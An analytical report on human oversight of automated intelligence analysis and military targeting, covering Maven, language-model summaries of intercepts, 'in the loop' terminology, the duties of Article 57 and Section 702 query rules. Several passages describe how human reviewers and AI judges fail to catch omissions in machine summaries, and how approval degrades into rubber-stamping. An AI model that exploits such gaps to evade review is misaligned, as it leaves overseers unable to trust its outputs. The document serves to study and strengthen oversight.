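# Human oversight of automated intelligence analysis in surveillance and targeting

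## Where people stand between raw data and a decision

Intelligence analysis turns collected information, such as intercepted messages or satellite pictures, into findings that a government or an armed force can act on. For most of its history, people did the listening, translating, comparing and writing, and other people reviewed the result before anyone acted on it. Software now does a growing share of this work. Such automated analysis can produce a match between two phone numbers, a summary of a hundred reports, a list of suspects, or a proposed target for an air strike.

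States use intelligence analysis to decide whom to watch in secret and whom to attack, two of the gravest things they can do to a person. The people who wrote the laws and military procedures for both mostly assumed that a person would do the analysis, or at least see it before it had consequences. A human checkpoint is a point between data and action that nothing passes until a person has examined it and decided. Lawmakers and commanders created some checkpoints deliberately. Others existed only because people had to do the work, and software can remove those without anyone deciding to.

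### One message, from question to report

A minister cannot sit in on a foreign government's meetings, and a general cannot stand beside an enemy's missiles. Martin, in *AI and expertise*, therefore describes intelligence as delegation: decision-makers hand over their senses, and the job of making sense of what those senses pick up, to a service that can go where they cannot. (Martin is the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst, and the article appeared in a CIA journal.)

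The delegated work has six steps, which overlap in practice: tasking, collection, processing, analysis, review and dissemination. A single invented item can show who is involved at each step. A government wants to know how weapons reach a militia, and its signals agency intercepts a forty-second voice message in which a man says, in a regional dialect, that the delivery will come on Thursday.

In tasking, a minister or commander states what they need to know, and officials turn that into a list of things to collect. Where the collection would otherwise be unlawful, somebody with authority has to approve it, often by warrant. Software has changed this step least, partly because the approval covers the intrusion and not the method of analysis. Horsley (2026), the inspector-general of New Zealand's two intelligence agencies, states in *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* that a warrant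 there authorises the intrusion, "not the use of AI as such". Whoever signs the warrant can therefore approve the interception of a phone without considering how much of the listening will be automated.

Case officers, interception operators and aircrews used to collect intelligence, but machines took over much of that work decades ago and produced more data than people could review. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), from Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, estimates that getting through everything available would take millions of analysts. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a satellite company's chief technology officer, who said one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody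 watched the footage. Any fair comparison with the past has to account for the fact that, without a machine's first look, data often went unexamined.

Processing, in the ordinary sense of making raw material usable (US surveillance rules define it more narrowly), used to take most of the labour. A linguist would have transcribed and translated the voice message, and a second linguist might have checked a doubtful word. According to an essay in The Cipher Brief, the US National Security Agency now has a programme that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, so that its analysts can sort millions of intercepts and read only the relevant ones. The director of GCHQ, its British counterpart, said in a May 2026 lecture that the agency was embedding the most advanced AI models in its operations to translate languages and "find needles in haystacks". ThePrint's *Russia scaling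 up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026) carries the full lecture.

Automated sorting deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. If the software ranks a voice message low, no analyst opens it, and later checks cannot correct the error because people examine only what the software passes on, unless someone deliberately samples the rest. Horsley, who had access to classified files, was reassured to find that neither New Zealand agency relied on AI outputs for decisions, and that both used AI for work such as triaging large bodies of data for human analysis. Those two findings are consistent only if choosing what a person will read does not count as a decision.

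The next step is analysis, which here means working out whether the man is expecting rifles or flour on Thursday. In Dstl's terms this is a puzzle, which more information can solve. Dstl distinguishes puzzles from mysteries, such as whether the militia means to start a war, which depend on human behaviour and may have no answer that anyone can check. An analyst facing a mystery would traditionally read years of older reports and write down a judgement with a stated level of confidence.

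American and British intelligence services now use language models to help analysts. The CIA's OSIRIS platform summarises open-source material and answers analysts' questions through a chatbot, according to The Cipher Brief. Britain's INDEX system lets analysts search government and outside reports and extracts the core information. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026), which tries to piece together what British agencies do, quotes a 2024 statement by the heads of the CIA and MI6 that their services used AI for tasks "from summarisation to ideation". Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) covers a speech that April in which the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced AI "coworkers" for analysts. These would draft key judgements and edit for clarity but would not, Ellis said, "do the thinking for our analysts". Key judgements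 are the main conclusions of an intelligence report and the part a busy reader is sure to read, so an analyst who starts from a machine's draft of them has already had some of the thinking done.

Reviewers used to be other people, such as a senior analyst, an editor, and colleagues in other agencies who had to agree. They check a report against US analytic standards, which require it to describe how good its sources are, separate information from assumption, and consider other explanations. Ellis's coworkers would also compare drafts against these standards, so the same set of tools could help write the judgement about the voice message and then help assess it. Human review is still slow. The Cipher Brief describes analysts who receive machine-generated correlations in seconds and then wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate, for someone to validate the sourcing, or for a manager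 to approve the product. The essay treats this wait as friction that leaders should remove. Some of it surely is, but the wait also gives people time in which somebody might ask what the man meant by "delivery".

At dissemination, a manager traditionally releases the report to its readers. The Cipher Brief reports that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers "with minimal human involvement". The extent of that involvement is difficult to establish. Defense One reported Ellis as saying that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, while Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described the same report as written with no human involvement. Neither account establishes whether a person read the report before it went out, which is what matters at this checkpoint. Readers may not be able to judge human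 involvement from a label either. CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a study commissioned by GCHQ and the body that prepares intelligence assessments for British ministers, uses "AI-enriched intelligence" for insights that derive "in part or in whole" from machine learning or generative AI. The term would cover both a report with one machine-translated sentence and a report that no analyst had touched.

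### Two uses of a finding

If the report concludes that the man moves weapons, the agency may put him under surveillance. An analyst proposes monitoring his phone number, a supervisor or lawyer checks that the grounds are good enough, and a minister or judge approves, depending on the country and the legal power used. Analysts may then search the data the agency already holds about him, which US law calls a query and regulates separately.

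Analysts used to start with a suspicion and then look for data. A system that scores everybody's contacts can reverse this order by identifying a suspect first, which tempts the analyst to write the grounds for suspicion afterwards. Whether British agencies work this way is not public. Privacy International concluded that their tools can likely map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. It drew on leaks, procurement notices and officials' speeches, so its conclusion is good evidence of what the tools can do but weaker evidence of how agencies use them.

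The other possible consequence is a target nomination, a proposal to attack a person, object or place. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) lists the typical stages as designating, identifying, analysing, tracking, vetting and approving a target. Analysts traditionally did the early stages and assembled the evidence, other analysts and military lawyers vetted it, and a commander approved the target. The commander almost never had first-hand knowledge of the target, so under the law of armed conflict, someone in that position is expected to ask for more information when in doubt. That doubt usually came from the people lower down who had handled the material.

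### How Maven moves a target

The Maven Smart System, the main American targeting software, now does much of that handling. US forces used it in the 2026 war on Iran. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, and the data company Palantir builds the platform. In May, as head of the Pentagon's AI office (renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to Newsroom America), Stanley (2026) explained Maven's origin to a US House subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record*. Analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies. Maven's engineers thought models could scan the feeds and alert an analyst as soon as something of interest appeared. This worked, but the analysts still had to carry each detection between eight disconnected screens, so the team rebuilt the workflow around the models.

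As CSIS describes it, the platform now gathers feeds onto one map. In 2024, the US command for the Middle East was drawing on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models search live satellite or drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target. A human analyst is responsible for validating the label. The user can then select the detection and get a ranked list of aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, compared by time, distance and fuel. The user can also order the strike and watch its effects in the same program. The platform also uses language models to answer questions in plain English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action.

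Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death*, a hostile commentary, quotes a public demonstration in which the Pentagon's AI chief moved a detection into the targeting workflow with a left click, a right click and another left click. This shows how little a person has to do in the software at that point, although demonstrations are meant to look easy and someone may still vet the target afterwards.

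An assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, cited by CSIS, found that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven could match one from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that was backed by more than 2,000 staff. Each of those staff saw something of the target and could have said that the building looked like a school, although most were not there as a safeguard and many must have spent their days copying coordinates and chasing files. CSIS holds that Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour or quality of judgement, but the evidence it gives covers only speed and headcount.

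Stanley told the subcommittee that Maven had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East had fallen from weeks to hours. He did not define where either interval begins or ends. Nor did he explain when a person must approve a target or what that person must have seen by then, so the figures cannot be used to work out how long a person spends reviewing a target. He also said that software agents on another Pentagon platform now provide real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict, for which an officer would once have had to ask a lawyer or open a manual.

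Stanley counted over 50,000 Maven users in May and spoke of scaling to three million. Vincent (2026) reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that the Marine Corps widened access across the service from October 1. The AI chief told Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, that by September the platform had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Each replacement reduces copying between systems, which removes a chance for a second person to look at the data.

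### In, on and out of the loop

The usual reassurance about these systems is that a human remains in the loop, which strictly means that the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene before the action takes effect.

These terms are less informative than they seem. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) trace the loop metaphor to engineering diagrams of remotely operated machines, where information flows from the sensors to a controller and instructions flow back. They argue that a decision about a suspect has no such return path, and everyday speech adds confusion, because keeping a colleague "in the loop" only means keeping them informed. They prefer to ask what the person can see, when the person can intervene,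 and whether the intervention changes anything.

Whether a human is in the loop also depends on which act is meant. Maven, as CSIS describes it, has a human in the loop for the strike. But if the act is drawing a yellow box around a truck, or ranking one detection far above another in a list, the software does it before a person is involved.

A decision-support system advises a person who formally decides. Nadibaidze and colleagues use the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon, which is one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention once someone has activated it. Maven is a decision-support system. Armed forces have used such software for decades, for instance to calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, which a navigator could check by hand. The newer systems learn from large volumes of data, and often nobody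 can trace how they get from input to output. Nadibaidze and colleagues object to the word "support" because it presumes that the software strengthens the human's role, when it may weaken it.

Rozouvan (2026), who interviewed Palantir staff in May, shows in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* how far a system can move towards the other category while keeping its label. In one set-up, a person approves the target and the platform connects everything else, from sensor to weapon. A Palantir representative gave the example of a message that goes straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, so that the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the missile. The company's UK defence lead told Rozouvan that a human stays in the loop and that the military chooses, within the law, how much to automate, but both statements can be true of a system in which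 the person only taps once on a phone.

### What a checkpoint can do

The useful question about any human check is what the person can accomplish. There are five possibilities, each with different requirements.

The simplest role for a person is to stop an action. The person needs authority and enough time, and the default must be that nothing happens. They do not need to understand the action, just as a sentry who lets nobody through after midnight does not need to know anything about the people he stops.

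A checkpoint can also require someone to state why they selected a particular man's phone or a particular building, and keep that reason on file. Much of the effect comes before anyone reads the reason, since a person who cannot think of a presentable one may drop the idea. The effect weakens if the form accepts any answer or if the software fills in the form.

Most people who ask for human review want the reviewer to catch errors, which is the most demanding of the five. The reviewer must understand what kinds of mistake the system makes and have something to compare its output with. If the voice message is mistranslated, a reviewer who reads only the translation will still find it clear. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, observe that another review can help when people miss a failure through carelessness, but that reviewers who all lack the necessary understanding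 will keep missing it, however many there are.

People can also refuse to take part or report what they have seen, even if they have no authority to stop an action. The linguist who realises that the "weapons smuggler" is a journalist can decline to continue, or go to an inspector or a newspaper. Nobody writes this function into a procedure, and it weakens when a programme needs fewer people, because a programme that needs 20 can select those willing to do the work, while one that needs 2,000 has to be tolerable to most of them.

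Finally, a checkpoint supplies someone who must answer for the result. Accountability requires a record and an identifiable person or body who must explain the decision to someone entitled to ask, and who can face consequences for it. The British Ministry of Defence seems to meet only part of this standard for its own policy documents. Thomas (2026) reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, based on a freedom-of-information request, that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information and does not centrally track where AI is used in these documents. Anyone who wanted to ask about the checking would therefore have trouble finding the official responsible.

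### Checkpoint, control and oversight

"Control" and "oversight" are often used in place of "checkpoint", but they mean something different. Control means setting what the system may do, on which data and above what threshold, and being able to change or halt it while it runs. Oversight means supervising the system, which includes reviewing afterwards what it did. Manheim and Homewood distinguish the two by time and level. In their account, control is practical and happens before or during operation, while oversight happens afterwards or at the level of policy and management. Oversight that tries to prevent a failure needs some form of control to do so.

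They would count a working checkpoint as one kind of control, though they admit that the boundary depends on where one draws the edges of the system. An inspector at the end of a production line can be described as part of the factory or as an outside supervisor of it. Still, the checkpoint is worth treating separately because it deals with one item at a time. Someone can examine every item that comes through and have no say over the machine that sends them, or run the machine for years without examining any.

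An analyst may have to write a justification before a database will return any results. She has no control, since she doesn't decide what the database holds or how it ranks results, and she isn't overseeing anything. She is only checking herself, but this is still useful. To look up a former partner, she would have to file a lie under her own name. If her supervisor orders an improper search, she has to write a reason for it, and she can refuse. The requirement is poor at catching errors because there are no results yet to check, although she may notice while typing that she has the wrong number. Much of its remaining value depends on whether an inspector ever reads the justifications. That review would be oversight, and the requirement creates the records for it.

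An officer who receives forty names that software has proposed for attack, each with a score, and approves the list without seeing the evidence is in the loop by the definition above, since nothing can happen until he approves. He is not a human checkpoint, because he has decided without examining. He can stop the action entirely, but the only reason he could give for approving it is that the system listed these people. He might catch a name that appears twice, or one he happens to know is dead. He could refuse to sign such lists at all, which would take courage, but he cannot reject only the wrongful entry, because he cannot tell which it is. Because he signed the list, he can be made to answer for the result, whether or not it is fair to blame him. Manheim and Homewood call such approval a "veneer of human oversight" on an essentially automated process.

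Small changes would turn the officer's role into a checkpoint, control or oversight. He would be a checkpoint if he had the evidence behind every name and the time to read it. He would have control if he could raise the score at which a name enters the list, though he still would not have examined anyone. A colleague who checked ten of the forty files against the evidence next month would be doing oversight. That might improve the next list, but it would come too late for anyone wrongly killed because of this one.

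## Why a rule requiring a human becomes hard to write

The officer who signs a list of forty names without seeing the evidence complies with any rule that asks only for human approval. Suppose a legislator wants a rule that he would break. The obvious move is to name some work that a person has to do before signing, and to forbid handing that work to software. Such a human-only requirement is awkward to write once software does most of the analysis. The argument for why has four premises:

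1. A human-only requirement must name the step that it reserves for people.
2. Rules usually name the step by its function: a person must assess the information, select the target or verify the match.
3. Software now performs those functions, at the very point where the rule's authors expected human control to operate.
4. The person can then only repeat the software's work or ratify it.

If an agency's staff repeat the machine's analysis, the agency loses most of what it gained by automating, but if they simply approve the results, it keeps the gain and satisfies the rule only as a formality. If the premises are right, no wording of the rule can secure both the human judgement and the machine speed that the legislator wanted.

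Existing laws do name functions that people must perform. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty with the main rules on targeting, those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (which exempts military and national-security uses) requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to monitor them and detect anomalies. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, calls human review a "load-bearing premise" of such rules. In 1977, only a person could properly verify a target, so the Protocol's drafters had no reason to specify how much of the work a person must do.

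### From fire buttons to target lists

The worry predates language models. According to *Flow-by-Flow*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that automation leaves people with the tasks they are worst at: watching a system that usually works and stepping in when it fails in an unfamiliar way.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons turned this into a demand for "meaningful human control". Trabucco, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, traces the phrase to a 2013 report by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation. The report asked for information for the operator, a positive human action to start each attack, and accountability afterwards. The information was to include why any specific object "has been suggested as a target", so Article 36 already expected that something other than the commander might suggest targets.

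Roff and Moyes began from two premises in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper for diplomats in Geneva. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense. They wrote that meaningful human control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action with a chance to intervene, and accountability. They did not specify how much of each is required, and used the word "meaningful" to mark what diplomats still had to work out.

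Roff and Moyes also noticed that the commander's information comes from a wider system of people and machines, and that other systems may influence how much she trusts it. They did not pursue this point far, but it matters for data analytics because a commander could have complete control over a missile without controlling the analysis she used to decide where to send it.

Trabucco accepts that requiring a person to authorise every attack counts as meaningful human control, but objects that it "negates the added advantage" of autonomy, because human thinking is the slow and error-prone part that the military wanted to remove.

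Dorsey and Bo (2025) extend the argument to software that only advises. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* examines how the duty to take precautions applies throughout the sequence that US and NATO forces use, from setting objectives through developing and prioritising targets to the strike and its assessment. Taking the reported Israeli systems as their case, Dorsey and Bo argue that such software is increasingly involved in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions that matter legally. If they are right, a state needs more than final human approval to satisfy the law, because some of the judgement the law requires belongs to earlier stages. They want regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons.

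The meaning of a legal rule can also loosen without any change to its wording. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, describe operators whose job has become approving outputs instead of questioning the intelligence behind them. They warn that normalizing high speed may change what counts as a "feasible" precaution, since a commander can do very little in two minutes. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues, however, that a force that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use the lack of time as an excuse.

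Human Rights Watch interprets the duty better, but its interpretation requires someone to show that the hurry was a choice. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* distinguishes time pressure caused by events from time pressure caused by superiors who push staff to keep pace with the software. An incoming missile leaves only seconds to respond whatever anyone decides, but if staff get only seconds to review a building that has been on a target list for a month, it is because someone chose to hurry them.

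### Police files and general-purpose models

The most complete recent version of the argument concerns British policing. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) start with narrow tools, meaning software built and tested for one task, such as judging whether two photographs show the same face. The tool gives a score and has a known error rate. The officer who receives the score checks whether the match makes sense given what she knows, for instance that the man was in prison that week, rather than comparing the faces again. Her review adds something because she and the tool do different jobs.

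When an officer asks a general-purpose model, the kind behind ChatGPT, to summarise the intelligence on a family, it produces fluent paragraphs of analysis that she would otherwise have written herself. Relins and Birks argue that to find an error in them, she must already know the correct analysis or derive it independently. In the first case the system's contribution is redundant, and in the second she has to redo the work that the force bought the system to do. They call human-in-the-loop oversight of such tasks "conceptually incoherent", because it is supposed to provide both the time saved by automating the analysis and the safety of human judgement over the same analysis.

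They also doubt that a police force can reserve careful review for "high-stakes" uses. Summarizing an incident report looks like routine administration, but a supervisor may use the summary to decide whether a child is in danger. Intelligence work has the same problem, because a summary written as background reading can end up in a target file. They propose drastic remedies: prefer narrow tools wherever one will do, pause operational use of general-purpose models until there is evidence about how they behave in police work, and give an independent body the power to decide when the pause ends.

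Human review can be useful without replicating the whole analysis, however, because people often recognise errors in analyses they could not have produced. A reviewer who knows that the suspect cannot drive can strike out the sentence that says he drove, without knowing how the militia gets its weapons. A reviewer can also redo only part of the work. Relins and Birks do not measure how much effort checking takes, and the strength of their argument depends on how much a reviewer must redo to catch the errors that matter.

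### Four hundred messages

Suppose the agency has now intercepted 400 messages from the man who said in a voice message that the delivery would come on Thursday. A language model condenses them into a two-page summary, which cites 30 of the messages to support the claim that he arranges weapons shipments. An analyst has to review the summary before anyone proposes him as a target.

Suppose one citation is false, and message 87 does not mention a warehouse. The analyst can catch this by comparing each cited message with the sentence that cites it. At a minute per message, this takes half an hour, or less if she starts with the most important claims.

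Now suppose every sentence in the two-page summary is accurate, but the model left out message 212, in which the man complains to his sister about the price of flour and says the bakery cannot take another late delivery. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), a paper on detecting omissions, notes that an omitted fact "leaves no output span to verify". Nothing in the summary shows the analyst that a message is missing, so to rule out an omission she must read all 370 messages it does not cite. At two minutes each, that takes more than twelve hours.

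Reading a random sample of the messages is a poor way to protect this particular man. If she reads 37 of the 370, she has a one-in-ten chance of opening message 212. If five messages mention the bakery, she has about a 41% chance of seeing at least one of them. Sampling is still a good way to estimate how often the system leaves things out across thousands of summaries.

An analyst reviewing an automated analysis is more likely to find an omission if she can imagine what might be missing. For example, if she wonders whether the deliveries are food, she can search the messages for "flour" and find the answer in seconds. This is a strong reason to have reviewers who know the region and its trades, and to make them write down other explanations before they approve anything. Even then, they will only find omissions that somebody has thought of.

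Evidence from medicine suggests that a second program would be poor at finding what a summary leaves out. Medicine has the best measurements because hospitals use language models to summarise records and draft notes of consultations. Omissions are the most common failure found in evaluations of the summaries, according to *OmitEHR* (2026). In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of clinical notes, identical except for one planted error, and asked models to check them against the transcript. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the models scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at telling the flawed note from the sound one when the error was something added or altered, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission.

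Rewording the instructions did not fix this. The models improved when they first had to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, because this gave them specific things to check for. But the more sensitive of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean ones. The companion audit *One note in three* (2026) reports that it did better on omissions graded critical, catching 58.9% of them.

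The weakness also appears outside medicine. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed answer keys for a vocabulary task and caught 71% to 86% of planted wrong entries. The two smaller models restored only 10% to 15% of the correct entries that the researchers had deleted. The largest restored 37.5%, but it proposed more than five unsupported additions for every error-free key.

*OmitEHR* describes a more promising approach, which trains software on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use. The software learns which sentences in a record clinicians consider worth including, then flags important sentences that a new summary omits. Flagging them takes under 20 seconds and costs at most 13 cents. An analyst with a similar tool might have ten flagged messages to read instead of 370, which would weaken the claim that finding an omission means repeating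 the work.

How much this would weaken the argument depends on whether past reports are a good guide to what matters now. They may be a better guide for hospital stays, which resemble each other, than for intelligence analysis, where a detail such as a bakery may never have mattered in any earlier file. Judgements of importance are also unreliable. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the same details for importance, the models agreed barely more often than chance, and they agreed reasonably well only when given a written grading guide. An agency could write such a guide and define any sign of a civilian occupation as critical.

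Fox and colleagues also cite an experiment in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors, so people may not be worse at catching omissions, as the models are. But that finding may not apply to 400 messages, which are too long to reread as one could a consultation.

### Writing conditions into the rule

A legislator could write a rule that specifies what the reviewer must see, how long they have and what they may stop, without naming an analytic function. For the bakery case, the rule might bar anyone from relying on a summary to nominate a person as a target until an analyst with the power to send the file back has opened every cited message, searched the rest for innocent explanations, and recorded a view before seeing the summary's conclusion. These requirements would not become obsolete when a model gets better at "assessing". The rule would still have to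 specify when it applies, but it could do so by naming a consequence, such as a nomination or a warrant application, because consequences are easier to define than kinds of thinking.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several measures that such a rule could require, including an independent judgement before the reviewer sees the recommendation, written reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, a workload that leaves time to think, and audits of a sample of approvals. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) attaches a measurement to each condition so that an inspector can check whether it holds. The inspector might compare the median review time with the time available, or plant faults and count how many the reviewer catches. According to the same paper, an operator who never overrides a machine with a known, non-zero error rate "is not reviewing". If a system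 is wrong 5% of the time and an officer has approved 400 outputs in a row, he has probably approved about 20 errors.

Comparing overrides with errors requires an error rate, but Relins and Birks point out that open-ended text has no agreed standard of correctness for calculating one. An inspector can partly address this by planting faults, for example by deleting the flour message from a summary that had included it and seeing whether the reviewer notices.

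Two other problems are harder to solve through drafting. First, giving reviewers information and power does not ensure that they look. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) counts sustained motivation as a separate requirement, and no statute can make a reviewer stay curious. Second, the rule protects only people whose files reach a reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, notes that oversight depends on which outputs a system routes to people, as well as on how competent those people are. If an agency sends only low-confidence summaries for review, a high-confidence summary with missing information will go unreviewed.

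So the first two premises are weaker than they look. Rules can avoid function words, and a rule about conditions can stop an agency from passing off a signature as a review. But the review still takes time. If the legislator wants the reviewer to be sure that nothing is missing, the rule has to allow something like twelve hours, and the agency will object that it may as well not have bought the system.

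### Has software taken over the reserved step?

An armed force can argue that a person still does the verifying that Article 57 requires. On this view, software sorts and suggests, a person makes the legal judgement, and "verify" has always referred to that judgement. An ICRC report on decision-support systems describes a stronger version of this argument, that such tools help commanders obey the law because they analyse more of the relevant information, faster.

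This has some merit, especially if nobody would otherwise read the 400 messages. A summary is then useful even with an imperfect check, at least for deciding what to investigate next. It is less clearly good for the man with the bakery, because an agency that had read none of his messages could not have used them as grounds to nominate him.

Whether the operator still exercises judgement depends partly on what the software gives them. Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, separates systems that display gathered information, which the operator can still assess, from systems that generate target profiles. In a profile, the software has already selected which features count, and the operator who authorises it lacks the context that gave the data meaning. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) likewise treats intelligence processing and target nomination as separate uses with different problems.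 The distinction is sound, but a system can easily cross from displaying information to selecting it without anyone noticing. A map that shows an analyst the 50 highest-ranked detections out of 5,000 displays information, but the ranking also determines which detections she will consider.

Trabucco would look for human control in the work of developers, who set the limits of a system's behaviour, and planners, who decide where to use it, perhaps at sea or in a desert and not in a city. These are real human judgements, made with time to think, and they do not slow the software down. Roff and Moyes had already rejected this as a substitute. They read the law as requiring a human judgement about each attack, which general orders from someone at a higher level cannot satisfy. They worry that technology will lead people to define "attack" so broadly that one approval covers many scattered targets.

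The bakery case favours Roff and Moyes's view. A designer can make omissions rarer, and a planner could help a good deal by forbidding the use of summaries for nominations. But if the agency does use a summary, neither the designer nor the planner has read this man's messages.

### What checking costs

The claim that a reviewer must either repeat or ratify is really a claim about prices. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) gives a simple model of them. For a worker who hands a task to software and then checks the result, the expected cost is:

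cost of running the software + cost of checking + (chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × cost of doing the task by hand)

The last part is included because, in the model, a worker who finds an error redoes the task. Delegation saves labour only if the total is less than the labour of doing the task by hand.

Reading all 400 messages at two minutes each takes about 13.3 hours. Assume the summary has a one-in-ten chance of an error, and leave aside the cost of the software and the time spent writing. If the only possible errors were false citations, and the half-hour check caught them all, the expected total would be 1.8 hours (0.5 for the check and 1.3 for repairs), and the agency would save more than eleven hours. If the possible error is an omission, a check that is sure to catch it takes 12.3 hours, which brings the expected total to 13.6, slightly more than reading the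 messages without the system. Even if the analyst could repair the summary instantly, she would save only an hour.

Many useful questions resemble the citation check. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) uses Sudoku as its example: solving one takes a search, but anyone can confirm a finished grid by looking at the rows, columns and boxes. The same paper notes that for some tasks, checking takes almost as much effort as solving. An intelligence agency that asks which of two million phones was near all three bombings has a Sudoku-like problem. The search is enormous, and a person can confirm the answer from three location records. (The records do not show that the phone's owner did anything, or that no other phone was there.)

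Checking a long analytical product is more like the omission check. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) explains that a reviewer has to reconstruct the reasoning before judging it, whereas someone who does the analysis works it out along the way. Better models may not help much. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) observes that when generation improves, one user can turn out many more products at once, but someone must still check each one separately. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the same divergence and expects the cost of automating to fall faster than the cost of verifying.

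Laborious checks do not always become formalities. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) gives two professions as counterexamples. Physicians still review machine-drafted records because patients could be hurt, and lawyers check machine-drafted briefs because courts have punished those who did not. Penalties can evidently keep people checking. But the lawyers were punished for invented citations, which are the easiest errors to find. Opposing lawyers also had every reason to look for them, whereas no one in that role examines a secret intelligence file.

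### Which kinds of analysis the argument covers

The argument fails for findings that a person can check against a record in a few minutes. These include a match between two phone numbers, a vehicle at a given place in a satellite image, or the translation of a forty-second message, which a linguist can check by listening to the message. A rule that says "a person must verify the match" still works for these findings, provided the person has access to the record.

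A human reviewer can still improve on a narrow tool with a known error rate, if the volume is low enough. An officer may know, for example, that the man identified by face-matching software was in prison at the time. She can check four matches a day this way but probably not four thousand, since approval in the loop, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput". Relins and Birks hold that if a general-purpose model performs any step in a chain, even pulling names out of free text, the whole chain should count as general-purpose, so an agency could not have it treated as a narrow tool by packaging the steps together.

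The argument is strongest for summaries of material that nobody else will read, and for sorting that determines which material goes unread. It takes a different form for what Dstl calls mysteries, such as whether the militia means to start a war. A second analyst who repeats all the work on a mystery can only add another opinion. That opinion may be worth having, but calling it verification in a rule overstates what the second analyst can establish.

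A target nomination combines several claims. Someone can check the coordinates quickly and the man's identity with more effort, but the claim that he supplies weapons may rest on a summary. Article 57 singles out the remaining claim, that he is not a civilian. This is a claim that something is absent, and evidence that he is a civilian would be something ordinary, such as a message about flour.

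## When a machine search counts as surveillance

American surveillance law requires some analysts to write a justification before a database returns any results. That rule seems to have been written for a person typing a name into a search box. Software can now read every message in the database before the analyst starts work, sort the senders, and answer a question about all of them at once. Anyone applying the rule then has to decide which of these steps counts as the search.

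### Section 702 and its query rule

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect foreigners' communications abroad from American phone and internet companies, without a warrant for each person. The central limit, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026), is that targets must be people "reasonably believed to be located outside the United States". The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the programme each year and approves the procedures for choosing targets and handling their data, but it has no part in choosing the targets. The programme had nearly 350,000 targets in 2025, according to the civil-liberties lawyer Faiza Patel in Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports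 the government's estimate that the programme contributes to over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing.

Foreign targets also talk to Americans. Suppose the agency that intercepted the man with the bakery is American, and the sister he complained to about flour is a US citizen living in Detroit. The agency may not target her under Section 702, but it collects her half of the conversation along with his. Officials call this incidental collection, and the NSA has refused to say how much of it occurs.

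The query rule is meant to protect people like the sister once their messages are in the database. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the Texas Law Review, lists three conditions for searching it: a foreign-intelligence purpose, search terms that are not too broad, and a recorded justification based on facts. An NSA analyst who wants to search for the sister by name also needs approval from the agency's lawyers. The FBI in particular has often broken its version of these rules. Under the rules, though, an analyst cannot read the sister's messages, find something odd, and then offer that as the reason for having looked.

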